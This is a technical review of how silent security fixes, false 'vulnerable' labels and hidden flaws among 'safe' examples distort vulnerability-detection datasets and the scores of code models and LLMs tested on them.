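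One explanation for these results is that the diff often doesn't show whether a change fixes a vulnerability. The added line in `read_title`, which rejects titles longer than 64 bytes, fixes a vulnerability if an attacker can supply a longer title. It is only a precaution if every function that calls `read_title` already cuts titles to 60 bytes, and the diff doesn't show whether they do.

When Loose and colleagues examined Qwen3-Coder-Next's errors, they found that in 54% of the CVE-linked fixes it missed, the diff contained no decisive sign of a security fix. For example, in a fix to the authentication software Heimdal, the developer corrected a check in one function, but the crash it prevented would have happened in another function that the commit didn't touch. Many of the model's false alarms came from diffs that contained a familiar security pattern but fixed a flaw that the reviewers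 judged nobody could exploit.

Adding more code to the input didn't solve the problem. Loose and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they included the statements that control the changed lines or exchange data with them. They also tested RepoSPD, which draws on related code from across the repository. It raised the F1 of its underlying model from 0.59 to 0.66 on CVE-linked fixes, but still missed 91% of them at the 0.5% limit, the same share as the simple word-frequency program.

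An agent might do better because it can look for the code that matters in each case. The human reviewers worked in much the same way and spent most of their time recovering context. But *Favia* gives its agent a CVE to guide the search, and Han and colleagues don't give their agent the repository. Neither experiment tests an agent with the whole repository and no CVE, which is the combination most relevant to silent fixes.

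### Screening a whole repository

Suppose a dataset builder wants to screen a project with 100,000 commits, of which 1% are security fixes. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. The project then has 1,000 fixes and 99,000 other commits. With a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, roughly the best code-only result from Loose and colleagues, a detector would produce:

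- 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 true finds
- 0.005 × 99,000 = 495 false alarms

Only 29% of the flagged commits would be fixes, and the detector would miss the other 800 fixes. If the builder used these flags to relabel code automatically, the dataset would gain more than two wrong "vulnerable" labels for every right one. If only 0.1% of commits were fixes, the detector would find 20 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

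Test sets hide this problem because they contain such a high proportion of fixes. If 32% of the 100,000 commits were fixes, as in the data used by Loose and colleagues, the same detector would produce 6,400 true finds and 340 false alarms, a precision of 95%. VFFinder's precision of 86% is inflated in the same way, since 35% of its test commits were fixes. Its results imply a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 10% in a project where 1% of commits are fixes.

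The detector could still save people a lot of reading, since they would check 695 flagged commits instead of 100,000. A builder could also pass the flagged commits to an agent. *Favia* estimates that this would cost about $0.13 per commit at early 2026 prices, or about $90 for all 695. Running the agent on every commit would cost about $13,000. But an agent that sees only the flagged commits can only remove false alarms, and can't recover the 800 fixes that the detector missed.

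Results from a tool already in use are more encouraging, although it reads messages as well as code. zabuqasem's blog post *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes three months in which a language-model tool monitored ten open-source repositories. It reported 152 likely security fixes, of which 47 turned out to have CVEs and 41 were false positives. The other 64 are unaccounted for, so the tool's precision could be anywhere from 31% to 73%. It flagged 35 of the CVEs before their disclosure, by two days on average. The post's figures don't include the fixes that the tool missed, so recall can't be calculated from them.

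The poor code-only scores don't necessarily conflict with PentesterLab's view that language models make it easy to reconstruct a flaw from its fix. An attacker needs only one useful flaw and can check that it is real by trying to exploit it, whereas a dataset builder needs to find most of the flaws and keep false labels rare. PentesterLab also suggests that maintainers may need cover stories, such as presenting a security fix as an optimisation. If maintainers do this, commit messages will mislead both the detectors that read them and the researchers who use them to make labels.

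*Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) gives a small example of labels actually being corrected. It tests a detector that reads both commit messages and code, using commits from openEuler, a Linux distribution. A manual check of the test data found 12 security fixes among the commits labelled as ordinary, which raised the number of known fixes from 145 to 157. The detector had flagged three of the 12, all fixes for memory errors with CVEs. Checking only the 156 commits that the detector flagged would have left the other nine fixes labelled as ordinary.

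## How accurate are the "vulnerable" labels in function-level datasets?

Silent fixes keep flawed code out of the "vulnerable" group, and many functions in that group contain no flaw. Datasets usually label every function changed by a commit identified as a vulnerability fix as vulnerable. Those labels are correct only if the commit really fixed a security flaw, made no other changes, and changed only functions that contained the flaw.

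### How the rule goes wrong

Some of the commits don't fix a security flaw. *CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword search that picked up a commit changing a computer game's rules for attacking peaceful towns, because the commit message contained the word "attack". Links from CVE records can also lead to the wrong commit. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, supplies 36% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset Big-Vul. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that the links for most Chromium reports were wrong, because GitHub isn't the project's original home.

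Other commits fix a flaw but are tangled with unrelated changes. *MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the fix for CVE-2018-5269, which changed 15 functions. Only one of the changes concerned security, and the others replaced one kind of internal check with another. As a result, 14 of the 15 "vulnerable" labels that the dataset MegaVul took from this commit are false.

A fix can also require changes to functions that don't contain the flaw. If the developer of the image library had fixed `read_title` by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls `read_title` would have needed a small change, and the rule would have labeled all of them vulnerable.

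Finally, the flaw may lie partly in another function. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) discusses a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite that divides by a number it receives from its caller. The function crashes if that number is zero, but its own code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero. The researchers confirmed 151 functions from three datasets as vulnerable, and every confirmation required code or other information from outside the function. These labels are correct, but a detector given only the function can't verify them. When a flaw arises from the interaction of several functions, it's also unclear which of them should be labeled vulnerable.

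### How five datasets found their fixes

Zhou, Siow and other researchers who later worked on *SPI* published Devign in 2019. They searched the commit messages of four C projects for security keywords, and security researchers then reviewed the candidates by hand. Risse and colleagues write that Devign used keywords alone, but *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) and Croft and colleagues both describe the manual review. The public version covers two of the projects, the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU.

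Big-Vul and CVEfixes collect commits by following links in CVE records. Chen and colleagues instead built DiverseVul from websites where developers track security issues, choosing the two of 29 sites that linked to the most commits. To avoid commits that had introduced a flaw, they dropped any link whose comment contained words such as "introduced", and they checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

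Ding and colleagues made PrimeVul by merging the commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul (another dataset based on CVE links) and then applying stricter labelling rules. They left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security.

The table shows what would happen to the commit "fix length handling" in each dataset. The details of Devign's safe examples come from Chen and colleagues, and the details for Big-Vul and CVEfixes come from Ding and colleagues.

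| Dataset | Source of the fixes | Source of the safe examples | Silent fix with a CVE | Silent fix without a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Keywords in messages, then manual review | Functions changed by commits judged unrelated to security | Missed | Missed |
| Big-Vul, CVEfixes | Links from CVE records | Repaired functions, and functions the fix left unchanged | Found, if the record links to it | Missed |
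| DiverseVul | Links from security issue trackers | Repaired functions, and unchanged functions in the same files | Found, if a tracker links to it | Found, if a tracker links to it |
| PrimeVul | Four earlier datasets | Repaired functions, and functions the fix left unchanged | Found, if an earlier dataset has it | Found, if an earlier dataset has it |

Silent fixes can cause mislabeling most directly in Devign, which includes the old version of each changed function whether or not the commit was judged to be a security fix. If "fix length handling" had been sampled as an ordinary commit, Devign would contain the flawed `read_title` with the label "safe". In the other datasets, a missed fix puts `read_title` among the safe examples only if another, known fix touched the same file or commit.

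### What the audits found

Four teams have checked by hand random samples of functions labelled vulnerable. The percentages are the share of labels each team judged correct.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as correct | Devign | Big-Vul | CVEfixes | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | 50 from DiverseVul, 50 from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined | The flaw lies in this function and isn't spread over several | – | 25% | 51.7% | 60% | – |
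| Ding and colleagues | 50 per dataset | As above, by majority vote of three people | 24% | – | – | – | 86–92% |
| Croft and colleagues | 70 per dataset | The change is relevant to the reported flaw; doubtful cases count as correct | 80% | 54.3% | – | – | – |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 per dataset | The function is the source of the flaw, even if proving it takes other code | 47% | 39% | – | 65% | – |

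The two audits of DiverseVul nearly agree, but those of Devign range from 24% to 80% accuracy. Much of that gap comes from how the audits defined "vulnerable". Croft and colleagues asked whether a changed function was relevant to the reported flaw, and didn't check whether anyone could exploit it. They were unsure whether the caller of a vulnerable function should count as vulnerable too, so they accepted those labels as correct. The other three teams rejected them. Ding and colleagues also asked whether the commit had fixed a security flaw at all, and concluded that many of Devign's commits had not. That question is probably hardest to answer for Devign, because its commits came from keyword searches and many may have no CVE description to check.

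Chen and colleagues sorted the rejected labels in their audit by cause, which shows how much the definition of "vulnerable" can matter. In Big-Vul, 25% of the labels were correct, 15.6% belonged to functions that held only part of a flaw, and 9.4% belonged to functions changed to support the repair. Accepting partial flaws would raise Big-Vul's accuracy to 41%, and accepting supporting changes as well would raise it to 50%, close to the 54% that Croft and colleagues found. The other half of the labels belonged to functions that had nothing to do with the flaw.

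Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. This rules out a further explanation that Risse and colleagues offer for the high Devign figure, which is that Croft's team checked both "vulnerable" and "safe" labels, and that the "safe" ones are more often right.

Chance also plays a part, because the samples are small. The figures for Big-Vul and CVEfixes from Chen and colleagues come from one sample of 50 functions, some of which appear in more than one dataset. The percentages fit 8 correct labels out of 32 for Big-Vul and 15 out of 29 for CVEfixes. Big-Vul's true accuracy could therefore plausibly be from 13% to 42%, which includes the 39% from Risse and colleagues. But chance can't explain the gap between 24% and 80% for Devign.

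Even people who apply the same definition sometimes disagree. The two researchers on Risse's team spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions and agreed on 82% before discussing the rest.

The causes of the false labels depend on how the fixes were found. In the audit by Risse and colleagues, 54% of Devign's false labels came from commits that weren't security fixes, compared with 21% in Big-Vul and 3% in DiverseVul. Most of DiverseVul's false labels came from supporting changes. Better searches for security commits would therefore remove few of them, and improving the dataset would require a way to identify the vulnerable function within each commit.

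False labels also inflate scores. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these functions were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every function LineVul flagged counted as correct. With the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign and 50% on Big-Vul. Only 20% of the labels in the Devign sample and 46% in the Big-Vul sample were false, so LineVul seems to have been at least as likely to flag a harmless function as a flawed one.

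### Stricter rules and lower scores

PrimeVul's rules, described earlier, exclude most of the functions that tangled commits changed for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, 86% of the labels were correct when the function was the only one changed in its commit, and 92% were correct when the NVD description pointed to the function.

A later check by Gao and colleagues was less favourable. They ran a filter on 500 PrimeVul samples, and human experts confirmed that 107 (21%) weren't security fixes. The experts reviewed only the samples the filter had flagged, so the true number could be higher. They judged 97 of the 107 to be ordinary bug fixes or new features, so Gao's team and PrimeVul's may distinguish bugs from security flaws differently.

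Scores fell sharply on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on Big-Vul. The same model reached only 3% on PrimeVul, and 18% after training on PrimeVul itself. It is tempting to read the fall as the effect of removing false labels, but several other things changed at the same time:

- PrimeVul contains no duplicates, whereas 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test data also appeared in its training data.
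- PrimeVul uses older commits for training and newer ones for testing, while Big-Vul's split is random.
- Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test data are labelled vulnerable, about half the share in Big-Vul. F1 drops when flaws are rarer, even if the detector is no worse at recognising them.

The miss rate at a 0.5% false positive rate doesn't depend on how rare the flaws are, and it also rose, from 69% on Big-Vul to 90% on PrimeVul. So PrimeVul is harder for some reason besides the rarity of its flaws. Duplicates may not be the main reason, since LineVul's score hardly changed when Croft and colleagues removed near-copies from Big-Vul. That leaves the labels, the split by date and the different mix of functions. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have to correct them while keeping the functions and the split the same.

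The stricter rules recover no silent fixes, and they even discard a known security commit if none of its functions qualifies.

### Filtering with language models

Li and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need CVE records. They collected 5.4 million commits from 127,063 repositories and used keywords to pick out likely security fixes, which contained 43,029 changed functions. A language model then read each change along with the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and rated from 0 to 4 how clearly the change fixed a vulnerability. A rule based on names removed test code, which had caused many of the false labels.

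CleanVul checked 487 changes by hand to measure the effect of its filtering. Only 28.7% were real vulnerability fixes before filtering, compared with 90.6% of those rated at least 3 and 97.3% of those rated 4. Without the rule for test code, the share among changes rated at least 3 was 76.5%. The resulting dataset has 8,198 vulnerable functions. Gao and colleagues again found more errors, with their experts rejecting 69 of 500 samples (14%) from the strictest version.

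CleanVul can recover some fixes that CVE-based datasets miss, because it doesn't require a commit to have a CVE. But it first filters commits by searching their messages for keywords, so a commit with the message "Fix length handling" would probably never reach the model.

The cleaner labels have so far made little difference to small detectors. CodeBERT scored 58% on PrimeVul after training on CleanVul and 57% after training on PrimeVul. Both tests had equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing would score 50%.

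Mono, the system built by Gao and colleagues, also removes real vulnerabilities that nobody could be expected to recognise from the code. For example, one Android fix catches an error to stop a phone from restarting endlessly. The old code followed normal Java practice, and nothing in it showed that the error would crash the whole system. In another case, developers stopped giving certain accounts a placeholder email address because doing so broke a rule they had never written down.

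In mono, a language model first reads the patch, the commit message and any linked discussion, and decides whether the patch is about security. It classed about 31% of the patches in MegaVul as unrelated to security. One agent then tries to trace the cause of each remaining flaw, while another fetches the code the first one requests. If they haven't found a convincing explanation after eight rounds, mono discards the flaw as possibly undecidable.

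This happened to 1,106 of 5,573 CVEs. Gao and colleagues examined 100 of these by hand, agreed that 84 were undecidable, and attributed the other 16 to the tools or to noise. They estimate that 16.7% of the CVEs in MegaVul have an undecidable patch.

Mono makes a dataset fairer to detectors that read code, but it also makes the test easier by removing flaws that depend on runtime behaviour or unwritten rules. A high score on the filtered data would not show that a detector can find these flaws, which attackers may still exploit. Mono's first stage also discards some genuine fixes. Experts reclassified 19 of 150 discarded patches as security fixes, which would mean about 800 across MegaVul. MegaVul contains only patches with CVEs, so mono cannot recover silent fixes without CVEs from it.

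### Pairs of code before and after a fix

Even with perfect labels, a detector can score well through shortcuts such as recognising a project's coding style. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program only on word counts, and it scored about as well as the best published detectors on popular datasets. To counter this, several benchmarks pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version. For the image library, the detector would see `read_title` without the length check and with it, and would get credit only if it flagged the old version and cleared the new one.

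A detector that flags every function scores zero on this test. One that flags at random does best by flagging half of all functions, which scores 25%. PrimeVul has 5,480 such pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) presents JITVul, which takes 879 CVEs from PrimeVul and attaches the full repository to each version of the function. An agent can then look up which functions call the one under test, which functions it calls, and how they work. This should help it detect flaws like the division by zero in TensorFlow Lite.

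Silent fixes affect pairs less than ordinary test sets, because each safe example in a pair is a function that someone has repaired, rather than one in which nobody has reported a flaw. But pairs don't identify any silent fixes, since each pair is built from a known fix. False "vulnerable" labels also still affect the scores. If a commit only tidied up a harmless function, the right answer for both versions is "safe", but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. With 86% of the labels correct, a perfect detector would score only about 86% on pairs.

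The early results mainly showed that F1 can be misleading. In tests by Yildiz and colleagues, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% with a simple prompt but got only 1% of the pairs right, because it flagged nearly every function. As an agent that could look up other functions, it had a lower F1 of 58% but got 18% of the pairs right. The best pair score for any setup was 20%.

### How newer models score

Newer models haven't improved much on these results when given only a single function. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave seven models the same prompt on six sets of pairs. The models got 7% to 18% of the PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 13% for GPT-4 in 2024. They got 9% to 23% of the JITVul pairs right, without access to the repositories.

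The table shows four of the models. The last four columns cover 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk drew from PrimeVul, the OSS-Fuzz flaws in ARVO, and other commits that fix CVEs. "Reversed" means the model cleared the flawed version and flagged the repaired one.

| Model | PrimeVul pairs correct | JITVul pairs correct | Mixed pairs correct | Both versions flagged | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
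| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 12% | 18% | 53% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 9% | 11% | 82% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 17% | 25% | 53% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 23% | 21% | 44% | 11% | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets but never ranked above fifth on pairs. Its F1 was high largely because it flagged most functions. Across all models and sets, F1 correlated closely with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, and hardly at all with the share it got right.

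The pair score has its own weakness, because lucky guesses can raise it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, appears to beat Claude Opus 4.8 on this score, but it also reversed far more pairs. Random answers produce correct and reversed pairs equally often, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed share from the correct share to remove the effect of luck. On the mixed pairs, this leaves 16% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 10% for Qwen3-8B.

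Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, tested a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 435 PrimeVul pairs for ZeroPath, a company that sells security tools. The model got 13.6% of the pairs right when asked simply to list any flaws, and 23.2% when it had to justify each finding in detail and submit it to a second agent for checking. The results were unstable, though. With the second agent, the model got 40% of the pairs right in at least one of three runs but only 11% in all three.

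A function alone often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable, so these scores don't show that the models can barely detect vulnerabilities. Stronger models have also appeared since. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that got 64% of the same 435 pairs right by first working out how the code should behave.

A function's code alone contains some information that distinguishes flawed versions from fixed ones. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models as they processed the code. Given two versions of nearly equal length, the classifier typically identified the flawed one 78% of the time, although the models' own answers were close to chance. But it relied on signs of added code, and did little better than chance when the fix had removed code. It may have learned what a typical repair looks like rather than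 what makes code unsafe.

Walker used a second measure that depends less on the repaired version. The model succeeds if it names the flaw described in the CVE and doesn't report the same flaw after the repair, whatever else it reports. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 found 25% to 29% of the known flaws. It also reported flaws in 37% to 52% of the repaired functions. Walker thinks many of these reports were false alarms but points out that some may be real, since a fix removes one flaw and can leave others.

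## How much do hidden vulnerabilities among the "safe" examples change a score?

The audits of function-level datasets covered code labelled "vulnerable". Researchers check "safe" labels less often, partly because showing that code has no flaw is much harder than confirming a reported one. But wrong "safe" labels can lower a good detector's score.

### Checks of the "safe" labels

Loose and colleagues made the most direct check. They drew 200 commits from their C and C++ data, split equally among ordinary commits, security fixes with a CVE, and security fixes without one. Two security experts independently judged every commit, and a third settled the 11 disagreements.

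| Label in the dataset | Labels judged correct |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary commit | 92.4% |
| Security fix with a CVE | 91.1% |
| Security fix without a CVE | 28.8% |

The last figure rises to 66.7% if a security-relevant change counts as a fix even when nobody could exploit the flaw.

Security fixes made up 7.6% of the "ordinary" commits. These hidden fixes are the commit-level equivalent of hidden vulnerabilities. The share may be lower among a project's commits in general, because some of the merged datasets, such as Devign, chose their ordinary commits from the results of a search for security terms.

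The "fix" labels contain even more errors. Fixes without a CVE make up 60% of the labelled fixes in this data, so by the strict definition only about 54% of all "fix" labels are correct. A perfect detector would appear to miss the other 46%. Using only fixes with a CVE avoids most of this problem but leaves the hidden fixes among the ordinary commits.

Researchers can find some hidden flaws in functions by tracing known ones backwards. In *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*, Le, Du and Babar (2024) traced the lines changed by a known fix back to the commit that introduced them. The versions of the function between those two commits should contain the same flaw. In FFmpeg, for example, a variable with no starting value remained in one function for 5,121 days, about 14 years, while 258 commits changed other parts of it. Devign includes one of these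 versions as a safe example because the commit that touched it wasn't a security fix.

Le and colleagues found 4,551 such functions among the 24,369 labelled safe in Devign (18.7%), but only 519 among 151,801 in Big-Vul (0.3%). They checked 140 traced functions by hand, 70 per dataset, and rejected nine. In one of these, the tracing program had confused two nearly identical lines for different video formats.

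The Devign figure is probably too high, because the method starts from the dataset's "vulnerable" labels, and audits have found only 24% to 80% of those labels correct. If these errors carry over to the traced functions at the same rate, the true share of hidden flaws from this source is about 4% to 14%.

The method also misses many flaws. It needs a known fix, so it can't find a flaw that someone fixed silently. It also needs old lines to trace, and some fixes, like the repair to `read_title`, only add new ones.

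Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, examined 22 releases of Firefox for both silent fixes and earlier versions of known flaws, which took two people about 100 hours. Mozilla's advisories gave them 443 reported vulnerabilities. They found another 1,341 by tracing vulnerabilities reported later back to earlier releases, and 474 that Mozilla had fixed through its bug tracker without an advisory. They searched the tracker by security keyword, so they would have missed fixes whose bug reports contained none.

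Firefox therefore had about four hidden flaws for every reported one. But the releases contained 211,658 files in total, so less than 1% of the files labelled safe had a known hidden flaw.

### From hidden flaws to a false positive rate

None of these studies makes the calculation that follows, which combines their figures with simple algebra. Let *q* be the share of "safe" items that are really flawed, *t* the share of those hidden flaws that the detector flags, and *f* its true false positive rate, meaning the share of truly safe items that it flags. Then:

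measured false positive rate = (1 − *q*) × *f* + *q* × *t*

The first part counts real mistakes, and the second counts correct finds that the test treats as mistakes.

Suppose a test has 10,000 commits labelled safe and *q* is 7.6%, as in the audit by Loose and colleagues. A perfect detector flags all 760 hidden fixes and none of the other 9,240 commits. Its actual false positive rate is zero, but its measured rate is 7.6%, about 15 times the usual 0.5% limit.

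To meet the limit, the tester must raise the threshold until the detector flags only 50 of the "safe" commits. All 50 are hidden fixes, so the detector finds 50 of the 760 hidden fixes, or 6.6%. If labelled and hidden fixes are equally easy to detect, it also finds only 6.6% of the labelled fixes, so a perfect detector would have a miss rate of 93.4%.

The next table applies the same reasoning to all four datasets. It assumes that the "vulnerable" labels are correct, that labelled and hidden flaws are equally easy to detect, and that each Firefox flaw was in a different file.

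| Items labelled safe | Hidden flaws (*q*) | Perfect detector's recall at the 0.5% limit | Perfect detector's precision without a limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commits (Loose and colleagues) | 7.6% | 6.6% | 86% |
| Devign functions (Le and colleagues) | 18.7% | 2.7% | 81% |
| Firefox files (Croft and colleagues) | 0.9% | 58% | 20% |
| Big-Vul functions (Le and colleagues) | 0.3% | 100% | 91% |

The effect of hidden flaws depends heavily on the measure. Under the 0.5% limit, it depends on how common they are among the "safe" items, so Devign is affected most. The effect on precision depends on how many hidden flaws there are for each labelled one. Fewer than one in a hundred of Firefox's "safe" files is flawed, but Firefox has so few labelled flaws that four out of five correct finds would count as false alarms.

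The values of *q* for Big-Vul and Firefox are minimums because they count only flaws that somebody eventually found. A perfect detector reaches 100% on Big-Vul only because the known hidden flaws fit within the 0.5% limit, so Big-Vul could have a similar problem if it contains enough undiscovered flaws.

### Are hidden flaws as easy to detect as labelled ones?

The best code-only model that Loose and colleagues trained found about 20% of the labelled fixes at the 0.5% limit, well above the 6.6% ceiling. If it had found the same share of hidden fixes, *q* could be at most 0.5% / 20%, or 2.5%, because a larger *q* would have pushed the measured false positive rate over the limit. So either hidden fixes are rarer than the audit suggests, or the model finds them less easily. If *q* is 7.6%, the model flagged at most 6.6% of hidden fixes, about a third of its rate for labelled fixes.

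The audit is too small to decide between these explanations. The 7.6% corresponds to about five wrong labels among 66 ordinary commits, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 16.8%. A perfect detector could reach only 3% recall within the limit if the true error rate is 16.8%, or 20% if it is 2.5%.

The bottom of the range is therefore compatible with the model's result only if every "safe" commit it flagged was a hidden fix. Loose and colleagues examined a sample of the model's false positives and found that many were safe commits it had wrongly flagged. But hidden fixes were more common in that sample than among commits labelled "safe" in general. This suggests the model flags hidden fixes more readily than truly ordinary commits, though perhaps less readily than labelled fixes.

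Other studies have measured both rates directly. The last row of the table is the ceiling just calculated, not a measurement.

| Detector and data | Labelled flaws found | Hidden flaws found |
|---|---:|---:|
| File classifier, Firefox (Croft and colleagues) | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| LineVul, Big-Vul (Le and colleagues) | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| LineVul, Devign (Le and colleagues) | 48.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, commits (Loose and colleagues) | about 20% | at most 6.6%, if *q* is 7.6% |

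The Firefox result supports equal detectability, but the classifier used a very loose threshold. Fewer than 3% of the files it flagged had a known flaw. Similar detection rates at that threshold don't guarantee similar rates at a 0.5% limit, where a detector flags only the most obvious cases.

*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) tested five older detectors on code that was considered safe one year and received a CVE the next. Adding this code to the test as "safe" lowered precision because the detectors flagged most of it. Recall, which depends only on the items labelled vulnerable, stayed the same for most detectors and datasets.

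Most of the hidden flaws in these direct comparisons eventually became public. In the tests by Le and colleagues, the hidden examples were earlier versions of functions with a known flaw, which makes them unusually similar to the labelled examples. The assumption that detectors find hidden and labelled flaws equally well is more doubtful for flaws whose fixes are never announced, given the differences that Irsan and colleagues found.

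### Which detectors lose the most?

The measured false positive rate exceeds the true one by *q* × (*t* − *f*), so the error grows as the detector gets better at telling hidden flaws from safe code. If a poor detector flags flawed and safe code equally often, *t* equals *f* and its measured rate is correct.

This doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Some studies report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If hidden and labelled flaws are equally detectable, a share *q* of these comparisons is really between two flawed items, which amounts to a coin toss:

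measured AUC = (1 − *q*) × true AUC + *q* × 0.5

When *q* is 7.6%, an AUC of 1 becomes 0.96 and an AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.78. Every detector's margin over random guessing shrinks by 7.6%, so the detectors' ranking doesn't change.

Hidden vulnerabilities distort scores far more under a strict limit on false positives. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and a weak detector at a high threshold finds 5% of flaws and flags 0.13% of truly safe commits. Its measured false positive rate is 0.5%, so it meets the limit with a miss rate of 95%. The perfect detector's miss rate in the same test is 93.4%. The order is still right, but the scores show almost none of the difference in quality.

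The order can reverse when one detector is better than another at finding hidden flaws. Suppose that one detector relies on commit messages and another analyses the code. These figures are invented, again with *q* at 7.6%:

| Detector | Labelled fixes found | Hidden fixes found | True false positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relies on messages | 60% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.47% |
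| Analyses code | 60% | 60% | 0.1% | 4.65% |

The first detector meets the 0.5% limit with a miss rate of 40%. The second finds far more fixes without making more real mistakes, but to meet the limit, the tester has to raise its threshold until it finds at most 6.6% of them, which is a miss rate of at least 93%.

On the random split, Loose and colleagues found that CodeBERT's recall at the 0.5% limit was 61% with full commits and 15% with code alone. Hidden fixes could explain part of this gap. A recall of 61% would be impossible with *q* at 7.6% if hidden fixes were as easy to find as labeled ones, but many of them probably have uninformative commit messages. Hidden fixes can't explain the whole gap, because the code-only model also had a much lower F1. F1 is less sensitive to hidden fixes in this data, since a perfect detector would still have a precision of 86%.

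### Hidden flaws in the training data

Hidden flaws also harm training, because the detector learns that flawed code is safe. *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark. According to Paramitha and colleagues, the study compared detectors trained on all the labels known in hindsight with detectors trained on only the labels known at the time of each release, and tested both against the full labels. With the release-time labels, Paramitha and colleagues report average drops of 73.5% in precision and 43.5% in recall for Linux, and 37.0% and 8.7% for OpenSSL.

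Wrong "safe" labels may not be the only cause. People often report a flaw only after the affected release has been replaced, so the realistic training data contained very few vulnerable files. A detector trained on so few vulnerable examples would struggle even if the rest were labelled correctly.

Paramitha and colleagues object that Jimenez's team tested against labels that no developer would have had at the time. This matters for predicting the score a company would have seen that year, but the later, more complete labels are better for measuring how well a detector recognises flaws.

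The Firefox study shows a similar effect. The classifier's AUC was 0.70 when Croft and colleagues trained it on reported flaws, and 0.89 when they added the hidden flaws they had found. This gain probably overstates the benefit of correct labels. They tested the classifier two releases after the one they trained it on, a gap of only about three months, and the average buffer overflow in their data stayed hidden for 209 days. The same flaw could therefore appear in nearly the same file in both releases, and a classifier trained on that file's correct label could recognise the file in the later release.

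Le and colleagues reduced this risk by removing duplicates and by tracing only flaws from the training data. When they corrected the "safe" labels that their tracing had contradicted, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.31 on Big-Vul and from 0.53 to 0.59 on Devign, which had far more wrong labels. Adding earlier flawed versions that were missing from the datasets helped more, raising F1 to 0.33 on Big-Vul and 0.61 on Devign.

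### Auditing and correcting a score

The simplest remedy is to have experts check a random sample of "safe" items, as Loose and colleagues did, but a precise estimate requires a large sample. Measuring the true share of hidden fixes to within one percentage point takes about 940 commits if the share is 2.5% and about 2,700 if it is 7.6%. At half an hour per commit, the pace of the function audit by Risse's team, checking them would take roughly 470 to 1,350 hours.

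Checking only the commits that a detector flags takes much less work. In the CVE-only data that Loose and colleagues used, a test set has about 4,800 ordinary commits, so the 0.5% limit allows about 24 false positives. Experts could read those in a day or two. Whenever they found a hidden fix, they would correct its label and continue down the detector's ranking until they had confirmed 24 real mistakes.

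This check has its own biases. Reviewers who know that a detector flagged a commit may be too willing to see a flaw in it, so they should also receive commits that it didn't flag, without being told which are which. Each detector in a comparison needs the same check, because removing false alarms from only one detector's results gives it an advantage.

A tester who knows *q* and *t* can also correct the result without changing any labels, by rearranging the earlier formula:

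*f* = (measured false positive rate − *q* × *t*) / (1 − *q*)

However, *t* is usually unknown, and setting it equal to the recall on labelled flaws can give impossible results. For the best code-only model, with a measured false positive rate of 0.5%, a recall of 20% and *q* at 7.6%, the formula gives a true rate of −1.1%. With *q* at 2%, it gives 0.1%. A negative rate shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but the assumptions can also be wrong when the result is plausible.

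### Waiting for better labels

Dataset builders can also wait until people have reported more flaws, or update old labels as new CVEs appear, tracing each flaw back to earlier versions. How long they need to wait depends on the type of flaw. In the Firefox data, input validation flaws stayed hidden for 26 days on average, and use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, for 246 days. A dataset labelled after three months would still miss many of the use-after-free errors. Waiting also doesn't help identify flaws that were fixed silently and never got a CVE.

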